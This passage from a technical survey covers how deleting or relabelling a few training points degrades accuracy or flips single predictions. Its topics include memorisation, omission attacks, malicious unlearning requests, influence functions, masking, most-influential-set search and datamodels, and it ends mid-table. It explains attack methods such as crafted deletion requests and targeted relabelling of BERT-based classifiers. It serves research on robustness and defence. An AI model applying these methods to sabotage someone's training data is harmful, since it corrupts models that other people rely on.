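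A second experiment comes closer to that aim. Feldman and Zhang also estimated the influence of each training example on each test example, meaning how much including the training example raises the probability that the model labels the test example correctly. They selected pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those 888, only one training image reached the influence threshold.

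They then trained 100 networks with the training images in these pairs and 100 without them. Removing the images, at most 1,015 or about 2% of the training set, lowered average accuracy by 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%. Randomly deleting 30% of the same training set had lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. If the loss from random deletion were proportional to the number of images removed, deleting 2% would lower accuracy by about 0.24 points. The true figure is probably smaller, because accuracy falls slowly at first. By this rough comparison, the chosen deletion lowered accuracy at least ten times as much as a random deletion of the same size would.

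The comparison favours the chosen deletion, because the deleted images were selected using the same test images on which the loss was then measured. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The same deletion would probably do less harm on new test images. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, some split between the training and test sets. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the influences Feldman and Zhang found were below that level.

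The loss of 2.54 points is slightly more than the theoretical limit of η, which is 2 points for a deletion of 2%. The limit does not strictly apply here, because the training set is small for such a flexible network and the selection used the test images. The loss is still of the same order as the limit, since deleting about 1,000 of the 50,000 training examples caused about 250 extra errors on 10,000 test images.

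### Rare subpopulations

Feldman proposed an explanation in 2019, before these experiments. Image collections consist of many subpopulations, such as bees on flowers or bees seen from below. A few are common, but many are so rare that the training set contains only one or two examples of each. If a network cannot recognise a rare subpopulation from examples of the others, its accuracy on that subpopulation depends on memorising those one or two examples.

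Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training examples belong to nine common subpopulations, with 100 examples each, and the other 100 each belong to a different rare subpopulation. The test data have the same composition, and the network classifies a subpopulation correctly only if at least one training example of it remains. Deleting 100 examples at random removes about ten of the rare ones, so accuracy falls by about 1 percentage point. Deleting the 100 rare examples lowers accuracy by 10 points, the theoretical maximum for η = 10%.

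Real datasets also contain mistakes, and a mistake looks much like a rare case. A photograph of a bee from an unusual angle and a photograph of a moth labelled "bee" are both unlike the other bees. According to Feldman's theory, a learner often cannot tell them apart statistically, so it has to memorise both to benefit from the real bee. The results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 fit this account, since the images with high scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. This mixture also explains why deleting all the memorised examples lowered accuracy by only a third more than random deletion did, since some of them contributed nothing to accuracy.

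Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, found that one rare example can matter for more than its near-copies in the test data. They analysed a linear model that predicts a number from many features, most of them rare. The model can learn some features from a single training example and then make good predictions for combinations of them that never occurred in training. If a feature never appears in the training data, the model gives it a weight of zero. Deleting the only example with feature j therefore adds

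pⱼ(βⱼ\*)²

to the expected squared error, where pⱼ is how often the feature occurs and βⱼ\* is its true weight. The error appears in every test case that contains the feature, whatever it is combined with.

Zhou and colleagues trained neural networks to add three digits, each shown in a separate image. They also included handwritten characters from Omniglot, which covers many alphabets, and let each kind of character appear exactly once in training. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle test inputs with two such characters if they had memorised the training data. Networks did much worse when a strong penalty on large weights kept them from memorising. The experiments didn't involve deleting examples, but the result suggests that deleting one would affect all the sums in which its character occurs.

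### Influential points are not always useful

An adversary who deletes the training points with the highest estimated influence will not always lower accuracy. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They ranked the images by an estimate of influence that avoids retraining and deleted the highest-ranked ones, but test accuracy did not consistently fall. They suggest that many of these images were outliers, ambiguous cases or labelling errors. In a similar experiment on MNIST, by contrast, test loss rose 2.1 times as fast as under random deletion.

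That explanation is plausible. In another experiment, they gave wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the training images by self-influence, a quantity closely related to memorisation. The top 20% contained 94.1% of the wrong labels. An adversary who deleted those images would help the defender by removing most of the labelling errors.

But training only the last layer also makes deletion less harmful. The rest of the network turns each image into a list of features, and deleting CIFAR-10 images cannot affect features learned from ImageNet. Feldman and Zhang had already taken the features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and trained new last layers on random 70% subsets. Accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as with all the data, whereas whole networks trained on such subsets reached 72.3%. Only 38 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared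 with 18,099 when they trained the whole network each time. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence about networks that learn their features from the data under attack.

An example is influential if removing it changes predictions a lot, and useful if removing it makes them worse on balance. With infl(i, j) for the influence of training example i on the probability of a correct answer for test example j, deleting example i changes the expected accuracy on N test examples by

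−(1/N) Σⱼ infl(i, j).

The effect of deleting a training example depends as much on the sign of its influence as on the size. A mislabelled example of a moth may have a memorisation score near 1 and still have no influence, or a negative one, on the test examples. Deleting it then leaves accuracy unchanged or even raises it.

*HyperCore* (2025) reports results on a version of CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Training on all the images gave an accuracy of 90.8%. When an established selection method called CAL discarded 10% of the images, accuracy rose to 91.9%, and after it discarded 40%, accuracy was still 90.6%. With half the images gone, accuracy was 89.1% under CAL and 80.6% under another selection method, Glister. With 70% gone, it was 83.9% under CAL and 57.2% under Glister. Both methods aim to preserve accuracy, so even without an adversary, accuracy after a large deletion can depend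 heavily on which images remain.

### Omission attacks on a single prediction

To change one prediction, an adversary needs to delete only the training examples that support it. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) tested omission attacks, which only delete data. The adversary picks a test example that the classifier labels correctly and a wrong label for the classifier to give it instead. The simplest attack deletes the k training examples closest to that test example, skipping any that have the chosen wrong label. This requires a measure of distance but no knowledge of the classifier. The attacks that need more computation retrain a classifier many times to search for a better set of deletions.

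The adversary could delete at most √n of the n training examples. Each MNIST training set had 400 images, 200 for each of two digits, and the adversary deleted 20 of them, or 5%. The limit is a smaller share of a larger training set, falling to 2% for 2,500 examples and less than 0.5% for 50,000.

Success rates depended heavily on what the adversary knew. When the adversary knew the victim's exact configuration, the best attack succeeded every time against a small neural network on MNIST and 80% of the time against a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. On artificial two-dimensional data, it succeeded 58% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of classifier. On CIFAR-10, the adversary did not know the victim network and used another network to measure distances between images. Against three networks trained on 250 images per class, the attack succeeded 14%, 15%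 and 25% of the time. An earlier benchmark of poisoning attacks had reported an average success rate of 8.5% for the first two.

Barash and colleagues describe the change in overall accuracy as negligible in all their experiments. In their theory, the adversary removes examples with the target's correct label from a small region around it, so the learner predicts the wrong label there. The error this adds to the learner's ordinary error is at most the probability that a new example falls in that region and has the removed label. If the region is small, few other test examples are affected.

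These attacks leave nothing false in the training set, so a filter for suspicious examples can't detect them. But a defender who knows how many examples there should be can notice that some are missing. The training sets in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments were far smaller than the full datasets, and with more data, a target would probably have more neighbours to delete.

### Deletion requests that break the update

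An adversary can also exploit the shortcuts that unlearning systems use instead of retraining. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, attacked a family of unlearning methods based on gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the parameters to lower the loss on the training examples. Gradient ascent changes them to raise the loss on the images in a deletion request, until the network handles those images like ones it never trained on.

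The adversary in these experiments requests the deletion of images that were never in the training set. They look like real training images, but the adversary has altered their pixels so that the update meant to delete them does as much damage as possible to the network's other predictions. With full access to the network, the adversary can calculate how each pixel affects the update's outcome. Requests to delete 10 to 100 images reduced test accuracy to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. When the adversary could only query the network's loss, the lowest accuracies were 8.5% and 1.3%. An ordinary request to delete ten CIFAR-10 images left test accuracy at about 87%.

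Full retraining would defeat this attack, so the collapse in accuracy is due only to the update rule. Because the altered images are not in the training set D, removing them leaves D unchanged, and the retrained network is as accurate as before.

A system could instead respond to each request by unlearning the most similar stored image. This keeps the altered pixels out of the update, but the adversary can still choose which real images to name. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of each size from the CIFAR-10 training data and applied gradient ascent to each. The worst set of ten images produced an error of 30.9% on the remaining training images, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. The update rule still causes most of the harm even though every deletion is genuine.

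An update can also ruin a network without any adversary, as in Jasiorski and colleagues' experiments. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) studies another method with this problem, which adds random noise to the parameters while continuing to train on the remaining data. The noise makes it possible to prove that the result is close to a reference model that never used the deleted data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover with further training. The proof still holds after such a drop, because the reference model goes through the same noisy procedure and may be just as inaccurate. Dolgova and Stich avoid much of the damage by adding noise to one block of parameters at a time. Their method does not address altered requests, which remain difficult to detect by checking them against stored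 data. Huang and colleagues tested six such checks, and none could reliably reject malicious requests without also rejecting many honest ones, such as requests with compressed copies of real training images.

### The worst deletion of 1% or less

None of these studies measures how much overall accuracy a deep network can lose after the worst possible deletion of 1% or less of its training data, followed by full retraining. Huang and colleagues came closest in one respect, by drawing 500 random sets of CIFAR-10 images at each of several sizes and measuring the error after exact removal of each set. The harm from the worst set increased only slightly with set size. But they measured the error on the remaining training images, and random draws are a poor way to find the worst case. A random 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set, for example, would contain on average only about ten of the roughly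 1,000 images that Feldman and Zhang selected for their influence.

If those images contributed equally to the loss of 2.54 points, deleting 500 of them, or 1% of the training set, would lower accuracy by very roughly 1.25 points. Deleting the most influential half would lower it more, but this estimate again depends on using the test images to choose the deletions. A fair measurement would use one set of images to choose the deletions and another to measure the loss.

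## Finding the set of points whose removal does most damage

An adversary with k deletions to spend has to choose among all sets of k training points. The most damaging choice is the set S whose removal changes some quantity f the most. That quantity could be a coefficient of the model, its output on one test point or its average loss on a test set. If θ̂ denotes the parameters from training on all n points and θ̂₋S those from retraining without S, the adversary wants the S that maximises

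f(θ̂₋S) − f(θ̂).

Statisticians call it the most influential set of size k.

Checking every set is feasible only for the smallest problems. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that at a microsecond per set, checking every set of ten points out of 100 would take about 200 days, and every set of eleven about four and a half years. The CIFAR-100 training set contains more than 10¹²⁰⁰ sets of 500 images, and checking even one exactly requires training a network.

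Much of the research on shortcuts comes from statistics and economics, where researchers worry about studies whose conclusions depend on a handful of people, rather than about an adversary. Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager showed in 2020 that removing 15 of more than 16,500 households from a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor borrowers) produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. Most of this work concerns least squares, which fits a line or plane by minimising the sum of squared errors and predicts a number instead of a class. A simple formula gives the exact effect of any given deletion on a least-squares fit, so researchers can check how far each shortcut's estimate is from the true effect.

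### The influence function

The usual shortcut starts with one point. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out the derivation. Add a small extra weight ε to the loss of example zᵢ, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(zⱼ, θ) + ε ℓ(zᵢ, θ).

Every example already has weight 1/n, so ε = −1/n removes example i altogether. Let δ be the distance that the minimum moves. At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss was zero, so at the new one it is about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient of the whole expression has to be zero at the new minimum, which gives Hδ + ε∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) ≈ 0. With ε = −1/n,

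θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂).

Multiplying by the gradient of f turns this movement of the parameters into a change in f:

f(θ̂₋ᵢ) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂).

This estimate is the influence function. The gradient ∇ℓ is large if a small change in the parameters would make the model fit the example much better. The inverse Hessian makes the estimated parameter change larger in directions where the data barely constrain the parameters, and 1/n is the example's share of the training loss. The formula uses the Hessian of the full training set, although deleting an example changes it.

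The score of a set of points is usually the sum of its members' scores. The best set of size k is then the k points with the highest scores, and finding it takes one training run and a sort. Broderick, Giordano and Meager's robustness metric works this way. In least squares, a point's score for a coefficient is its residual (its true value minus the fitted one) times a term that depends on where its features lie relative to the rest of the data.

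### Masking

Suppose least squares fits a line through the origin, y = βx, to ten points at (1, 1) and two outliers at (10, 0). The slope is

β = Σxy / Σx² = 10 / (10 + 200) ≈ 0.048.

| Points removed | Slope after refitting | Slope predicted by adding influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| One outlier | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| Both outliers | 1 | 0.093 |

Removing both outliers changes the slope about 22 times as much as removing one. Each outlier contributes 100 to the denominator, while the ten ordinary points contribute 10 in total, so a single remaining outlier keeps the slope near zero. Either outlier therefore looks harmless while the other is present, an effect statisticians call masking.

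The problem gets worse as the outliers move farther away. If they are at (1000, 0), removing one changes the slope by about 0.000005, while removing both still makes it 1. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if two neighbouring points move towards infinity together, the sum of their separate effects tends to zero, whatever the effect of removing both.

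In the example, adding scores gets the size of the effect wrong but still ranks the two outliers first. In other datasets, it can rank the wrong points first. Huang and colleagues looked for datasets in which removing at most 1% of the points reverses the sign of a coefficient, and counted a method as failing if refitting without the points it picked did not reverse the sign. One of their datasets has 1,000 points scattered around a line with slope −1, plus one point a million units out in both x and y. The fitted slope is close to 1 with that point and close to −1 without it. But the fitted line passes almost exactly through the distant point, so that point has a tiny residual and therefore a tiny score, and the influence function picks an ordinary point instead.

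A second dataset has 1,000 points around x = 0 and a cluster of ten around x = 25. The slope is about −1 within each group, but the line fitted to all the data has a slope of 0.52. Removing the ten outlying points changes the slope to −0.99. Choosing points by adding up their individual influence functions selects a mixture of outlying and ordinary points, and the slope stays positive after they are removed.

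Hu and colleagues, in *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), studied the stricter task of finding the exact most influential set. They divide masking into amplification, in which points have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and cancellation, in which points offset one another. Their theory assumes the data are generated in a particular way, whereas Huang and colleagues make no such assumption but consider points that move infinitely far out.

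### Newton steps and greedy removal

Updating the Hessian when a point is removed partly fixes this problem. For a single point in least squares, this means dividing its influence function by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ measures how much the point's features contribute to the fit. Each outlier in the example has a leverage of 100/210 ≈ 0.48, so the correction raises the estimated change from 0.023 to the correct 0.043. For other smooth losses, the equivalent correction is one step of Newton's method with the Hessian of the remaining data. But adding the two outliers' corrected scores predicts a slope of only 0.134, because each score is calculated with the other outlier still in the data.

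Correcting for the whole set at once does work. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give the exact formula for least squares,

θ̂ − θ̂₋S = (X₋Sᵀ X₋S)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ r_S,

where X_S and r_S hold the features and full-sample residuals of the removed points, and X₋S holds the features of the rest. In the example, the numerator is −9.52 and the remaining sum of squares is 10, so the slope rises by 0.952, from 0.048 to 1. Once someone has named a set, its effect on a least-squares fit is therefore cheap to compute. The difficulty is in finding the right set.

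Greedy removal deletes the point with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates the effects of the remaining points, and repeats until it has deleted k points. Refitting reveals points whose effects were masked by others. Deleting the first outlier and refitting raises the second outlier's effect from 0.043 to 0.909.

Huang and colleagues compared greedy removal with the additive methods and with two optimisation algorithms for least squares, NetApprox and FH-Gurobi. Both algorithms search for the smallest set of points whose removal brings a coefficient to zero. NetApprox lets points have fractional weights and solves many linear programs. FH-Gurobi uses a commercial solver and can start from a solution with fractional weights (a "warm start"). The table shows how often each method reversed the coefficient's sign in six datasets, three artificial and three real.

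| Method | Successes out of six | Time for 75,000 points with 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Adding influence functions | 1 | 0.03 seconds |
| Adding exact single-point effects | 2 | 0.05 seconds |
| Greedy removal by influence function | 5 | 63 seconds |
| Greedy removal by exact single-point effect | 6 | 76 seconds |
| NetApprox | 5 | 60 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi | 1 | 4 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi with warm start | 4 | over an hour with only 10 features |

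The largest real dataset had 65,539 measurements of the activity of two genes in the visual cortex of mice. The additive methods could not reverse the sign of the slope with 656 deletions, whereas greedy removal changed it from 0.536 to −0.003 with 172. In a dataset of 340 house prices, a greedy method turned the apparent effect of pool area from positive to negative by removing three houses. The additive methods could not do this with three removals.

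The additive methods scored low partly because the test cases were chosen to expose failures. On several other real datasets, every method succeeded. The points that caused the failures had extreme leverage, and Huang and colleagues note that a simple plot would have revealed them.

### An exact search for one coefficient

Greedy removal can't undo an earlier deletion. Adding a thirteenth point at (1, −5) to the example lowers the slope to 5/211 ≈ 0.024. Suppose an adversary can delete two points and wants to raise the slope as much as possible. Removing the new point alone raises it to 0.048, and removing one outlier alone raises it to 0.045, so the greedy method deletes the new point first. It then deletes one outlier, which brings the slope to 0.091. Deleting both outliers would have raised it to 5/11 ≈ 0.455.

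Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast method that always finds the best set in problems like this one. For each point, let wᵢ = −xᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is its residual in the full fit, and let cᵢ = xᵢ². If T is the sum of all the cᵢ, removing S raises the slope by exactly

Σ wᵢ / (T − Σ cᵢ),

with both sums running over the points in S. This ratio is hard to maximise directly because each point's effect depends on which others go with it. But it is easy to check whether any set achieves a ratio above some value ρ. That is the case if some set satisfies

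Σ (wᵢ + ρcᵢ) > ρT,

and the set with the best chance consists simply of the k points with the largest wᵢ + ρcᵢ. The algorithm starts with ρ = 0, picks those k points, calculates the ratio they achieve and uses that as the next ρ. When the set stops changing, no set can do better.

Among the thirteen points, the new point has w = 5.02 and c = 1, and each outlier has w = 2.37 and c = 100. With ρ = 0, the algorithm picks the new point and one outlier, as the greedy method does. Removing them raises the slope by 0.067. With ρ = 0.067, the outliers score 9.09 each and the new point scores 5.09, so the algorithm switches to the two outliers, whose removal raises the slope by 0.431. With ρ = 0.431, the algorithm picks the same pair again and stops.

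Konrad and Kuschnig compared the algorithm with a full search on simulated datasets of up to 50 points and removed sets of up to three points, using more than 10,000 datasets for each of several designs. The algorithm always found the best set, but greedy removal sometimes did not. With a million points and k = 100,000, it took less than 0.2 seconds on one processor thread. A greedy implementation took that long with 10,000 points and k = 50. The new algorithm usually finished in three rounds and never took more than six in the main timing tests.

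They also applied it to seven microcredit trials, including those in which Broderick and colleagues had found small influential sets. Removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two of the trials, and removing 15 was enough to do so in all seven. Greedy removal usually came close to the maximum effect, although often with a different set. In a trial from Mongolia, however, it missed the largest possible decrease by a margin that widened as k grew. Huang and colleagues had found no realistic case in which greedy removal by exact effects failed, but they tested only whether it reversed a sign by removing at most 1% of the data, which is easier than finding the best set of every size.

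The method applies only to a single coefficient, or to a prediction that depends on the data through that coefficient alone. If the model has other features, the analyst first subtracts their estimated effects and keeps those adjustments fixed during the search. The result is exact for the adjusted data, but a full refit after the deletion would also change the adjustments. A classifier's test error does not have the form of this ratio.

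### When every small deletion is harmless

These searches reveal how fragile one particular dataset is. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, ask when a least-squares fit is stable under every possible deletion of k points. They assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that extreme values are very rare in both the features and the outcome, and that the features vary enough in every direction to determine the coefficients. The true relationship need not be linear. With p features, where p/n is below a small constant, the largest change in the coefficients after deleting a fraction η = k/n is with high probability at most a constant times

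η log(e/η) + √(η (p/n) log(e/η)).

The bound shrinks to zero as η does, even if the number of features grows in proportion to n. For a single coefficient chosen in advance, the second term drops out, and the remaining term is about 0.008 when η = 0.1% and 0.056 when η = 1%. Harm therefore grows almost in proportion to the budget.

The coefficients after the worst deletion are about as accurate as those from the full data if the number of deleted points, k, is also much smaller than √(np)/log n, which is about 109 for n = 10,000 points and p = 100 features. If k is a fixed fraction of n, the worst deletion moves the coefficients by an amount that does not shrink as n grows.

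For independent normal features and noise, all with variance 1, Azar and colleagues' lower bound implies that the worst deletion of 1% of the points moves a coefficient by at least about 0.04 in large samples. In a sample of 10,000, removing 100 random points would typically move it by about 0.001. The coefficient's standard error is 0.01, so an estimate of 0.03, which most researchers would call statistically significant, could change sign after the worst deletion. Coefficients that are stable in the theorem's sense move little in absolute terms, but a conclusion that depends on a small coefficient can still be overturned.

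Azar and colleagues trace the most striking reversals in economics to data that break the analysis's assumptions. A study of cash payments to poor households in Mexico has six datasets, one of which covers the consumption of 3,769 households that were not eligible for payments. Greedy removal reversed the estimated effect by deleting 21 households, which consumed 2,670 pesos on average, compared with 226 for the whole dataset. When Azar and colleagues replaced squared error with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, greedy removal needed 124 deletions. In another of the six datasets, five deletions were enough under either loss, but the original estimate was not statistically significant. A study of night-time light and economic growth was also fragile, but because its influential observations came from a few countries and years and so were not independent.

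Greedy removal alone cannot establish that a dataset is safe, because it may miss a more damaging set. Ittai Rubinstein and Samuel Hopkins developed ACRE, a method that calculates lower and upper limits on the worst change to a least-squares coefficient without assumptions about where the data came from. In one-feature simulations by Azar and colleagues, the upper limit was at most 1.3 times their theoretical lower bound when up to 5% of the points were deleted. With 200 features, the upper limit became very loose once deletions exceeded about 3%.

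### Whether an influential set is unusual

Every dataset has a most influential set of points, so the large effect of removing it may be due to chance. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for the fact that this set is the most extreme of an enormous number of possible sets. Konrad and Kuschnig's 2025 paper therefore uses extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of many random quantities behaves. If the set has a fixed size and the data have heavy tails, the maximum influence follows a Fréchet distribution, which makes enormous values fairly common. Such values are very rare under the Gumbel distribution, which applies if the tails are light or if the set grows with the sample but its share of the sample shrinks toward zero.

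Their test sets the suspicious points aside and splits the remaining data into blocks. It finds the largest influence in each block and fits the appropriate distribution to these maxima. In the Gumbel case, it also corrects for the blocks being smaller than the full sample. The p-value is the probability that ordinary sampling would produce a maximum at least as large as the observed one.

One application of the test concerned a disputed finding that rugged terrain helps African economies but hinders others. The Seychelles influenced that result far more than chance would explain (p < 10⁻¹⁶). For the Seychelles and Lesotho together, the p-value was 0.216, partly because the pair had less effect than the Seychelles alone. In the Boston Housing data, removing six of 506 observations reduced the estimated effect of crime on house values by two thirds, which was excessive by the same test (p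 = 0.001).

The Adult Income data, a standard machine-learning benchmark with 32,561 records, gave the opposite result. Removing 325 records, or 1%, could raise the coefficient for being male from 0.062 to 0.099 or lower it to 0.021, and neither change was excessive by the test's standard. So even when a dataset passes the test, an adversary may be able to change a coefficient by more than half by removing a carefully chosen 1% of ordinary records.

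The test is limited by its assumption that features and residuals are independent and by its reliance on a greedy search to find the maximum in each block. Konrad and Kuschnig also designed it to avoid false alarms, even though this means it misses some sets that are excessive.

### From least squares to classifiers and networks

An influence function for a classifier needs a smooth substitute for accuracy, such as the average test loss. The formula applies to any smooth loss, but the exact search, the stability theorem and the test for excessive influence are specific to least squares. Outliers may also behave differently in classification. In logistic regression, the gradient for an example is (σ − y)x, where σ is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is 0 or 1. The factor σ − y stays between −1 and 1, whereas a least-squares residual is unbounded, though extreme features can still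 make the logistic gradient large. Huang and colleagues list models with bounded residuals among the cases that nobody has yet examined for these failures.

Masking can also occur without outliers. The five interchangeable photographs of a red bus described earlier mask one another, so any ranking that scores images individually undervalues them. Feldman and Zhang chose the roughly 1,000 CIFAR-100 images they deleted by individual influence, so a deletion that took account of groups might have done more damage.

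Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of examples. With uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) and u_S for the sum of these over the set S, their estimate of the change in f is

(1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ u_S + (1/2n²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S,

where H_f is the Hessian of f, the quantity of interest. The first part is the usual sum of influence functions. Multiplying out the second part gives one term for every pair in S. In logistic regression, the term for two examples with similar features is positive if they have the same label and negative if they have different labels. If f is the test loss, removing two similar photographs of the same class therefore does more harm than the sum of their scores, as with the red buses.

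Heo and colleagues removed groups of training examples, retrained the models and compared the real effects with the estimates. They tested six combinations of dataset and model, with models including logistic regression and ResNet-9, a small image network. In all six, the new estimates ranked the groups substantially better than the usual sum did.

The extra term doesn't fix the error in the example with the two outliers. It corrects for curvature in f, but if f is the slope, H_f is zero and the prediction after removing both outliers is still 0.093. The error comes from the estimated change in the parameters, which the method takes from the influence function without correcting it. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues refines that estimate instead, but they reported that it worked less well for non-linear models.

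Another approach follows the whole training run instead of using the Hessian at the end of training. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives each example a weight wᵢ, where 0 means training uses the example normally and 1 means training ignores it. With the random seed fixed, an output of the trained model is a function f(w) of these weights, which has a Taylor expansion around w = 0, the full training set. The first-order terms add up the separate effects of the examples, and the higher-order terms describe how pairs, triples and larger groups interact.

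The expansion has too many terms to store, since the pairs alone number 1.25 billion for 50,000 examples, so Gunn stores summaries of the terms along random directions. For each direction, training uses short polynomials in place of numbers, and the coefficients of the resulting polynomials give the summaries for every order at once. To predict the model's output after a deletion, the scheme combines these summaries according to which examples are missing.

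The proof that this works depends on an assumption called stability. In its simplest form, the terms of the expansion must shrink faster than any geometric sequence as their order increases. Then a few orders are enough to predict the effect of a small deletion. The masking example shows what happens otherwise. With both outliers removed, the expansion of the slope up to order R adds up to

1 − (20/21)^(R+1).

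The first-order estimate is 0.093, the same as the sum of influence functions. The tenth-order estimate is only 0.415, although the true value is 1. The assumption therefore fails under strong masking.

If the assumption holds, the user can make the prediction error ε as small as they like, but training slows by a factor of roughly 1/ε² and storage grows to the equivalent of about 1/ε² models. For ε = 0.01, both figures are about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Gunn tested the stability assumption only in what the paper describes as "a minimal set of experiments" with microgpt, a tiny language model. It is unknown whether large networks satisfy it when hundreds of related examples are deleted. In its weakest form, the assumption covers only a fixed number of deletions, however large the training set.

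Gunn's error guarantee also applies to a deletion that does not depend on the random directions. An adversary who compares many deletions would need accurate predictions for all of them. By a standard argument, covering every set of k examples out of n multiplies the resources needed by about k log(en/k), or roughly 2,800 for 500 of 50,000 images. The adversary would still have to search for the worst set, because the scheme only predicts the effect of a given set.

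## How few training points decide a single prediction

Changing one prediction takes far less tampering than lowering overall accuracy. For example, a five-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the majority label of its five nearest training examples. If three of a test image's five nearest neighbours are cats, two are dogs, and the sixth nearest is a dog, deleting one of the cats changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog". Predictions for test images that didn't have that cat among their five nearest neighbours stay the same, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Every test image's prediction could depend on a single training example in this way, with a different example for each image.

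### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, measured this fragility in neural networks. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a network's output on one chosen test image from a list of the training images that the network learned from. To build datamodels for CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For every network they recorded the margin on the test image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer. They then fitted the formula

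margin(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ,

where the sum runs over the images i in the training subset S, and θᵢ is a weight for image i. The fit minimises squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, because most training images should have no bearing on a given test image. The penalty matters a great deal. Without it, 300,000 networks gave worse predictions than 10,000 networks did with it. The same networks serve for every test image, so only the fit has to be repeated.

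On new random halves of the data, the predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the true average margins. An adversary deletes a few chosen images rather than a random half, so Ilyas and colleagues also deleted between 10 and 1,280 images, selected in several ways, and retrained. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96.

That is better than one might expect from a formula that adds up separate effects, since masking can make such sums badly wrong. Training on random halves of the data probably helps. For any one of the five interchangeable photographs of a red bus, the other four are all missing from about one random half in 16, so each photograph gets a weight of 1/16 of the full effect instead of zero. The five weights add up to 0.31 of the true effect of deleting all five, which is too low but well above zero. If the networks trained on random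 tenths of the data, the other four would all be missing 66% of the time, and the sum would be more than three times the true effect. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels built from subsets of different sizes are good at predicting different kinds of deletion.

### How many changes flip a CIFAR-10 prediction

With a datamodel, the k most damaging deletions are the k training images with the largest weights. For each of 300 random test images, Ilyas and colleagues deleted the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained a few networks each time, and estimated how many deletions would bring the average margin to zero. They added 20% to that number to be safe, deleted that many images, and retrained again to check. For over 90% of the test images, the retrained networks got the image wrong on average.

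| Training images deleted | Share of the training set | Share of test images that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 | 0.08% | 20% |
| Fewer than 100 | 0.2% | Over 25% |
| 200 to 250 | 0.4% to 0.5% | About half |

(The last row is a range because the paper gives the number for half of the images as under 200 in one place and as 250 or less in another.)

These numbers are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller sets. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the search with older rankings, including influence functions and visual similarity. The best of these needed more than 600 deletions per image to flip 20% of the test images, while datamodels needed 40.

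Relabelling takes fewer changes than deletion. For half of the test images, giving wrong labels to 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction. Suppose the nearest-neighbour classifier is given a test image whose 30 nearest neighbours are all cats, with dogs beyond them. Each deleted cat is replaced by the next nearest neighbour, so the adversary has to delete 28 cats before dogs have a majority of the nearest five. Relabelling the three nearest cats as dogs has the same effect. Deletion only removes evidence for the correct answer, while consistent wrong labels also add evidence for a wrong one. Relabelling can therefore work even on a test image with plenty of support in the training data.

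The 35 images differ for each target, so this result does not mean that 35 wrong labels could halve the network's accuracy. The theoretical limit of 2η does not strictly apply to neural networks, but it would limit the combined damage from 35 alterations to about 14 of the 10,000 test images.

### Text classifiers

Datamodels require hundreds of thousands of training runs, but for simpler classifiers, influence functions can do the search in a fraction of a second. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of deletions that flips a prediction of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The features were either word counts or the output of BERT, a pre-trained language network. Their basic algorithm estimates how much each deletion would change the predicted probability, then adds up the largest effects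 until they would move the probability across the classification threshold. An improved version updates the parameters as if those points were gone, recalculates the effects and looks for a smaller set within the first one. On movie reviews with word counts, this reduced the average set from 247 points to 151.

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) adapts the basic algorithm to relabeling training points. For each search, the table shows the share of test points for which it found a set, then the share for which the prediction actually flipped after retraining.

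| Task | Features | Average set to remove | Removal: found, flipped | Relabelling: found, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
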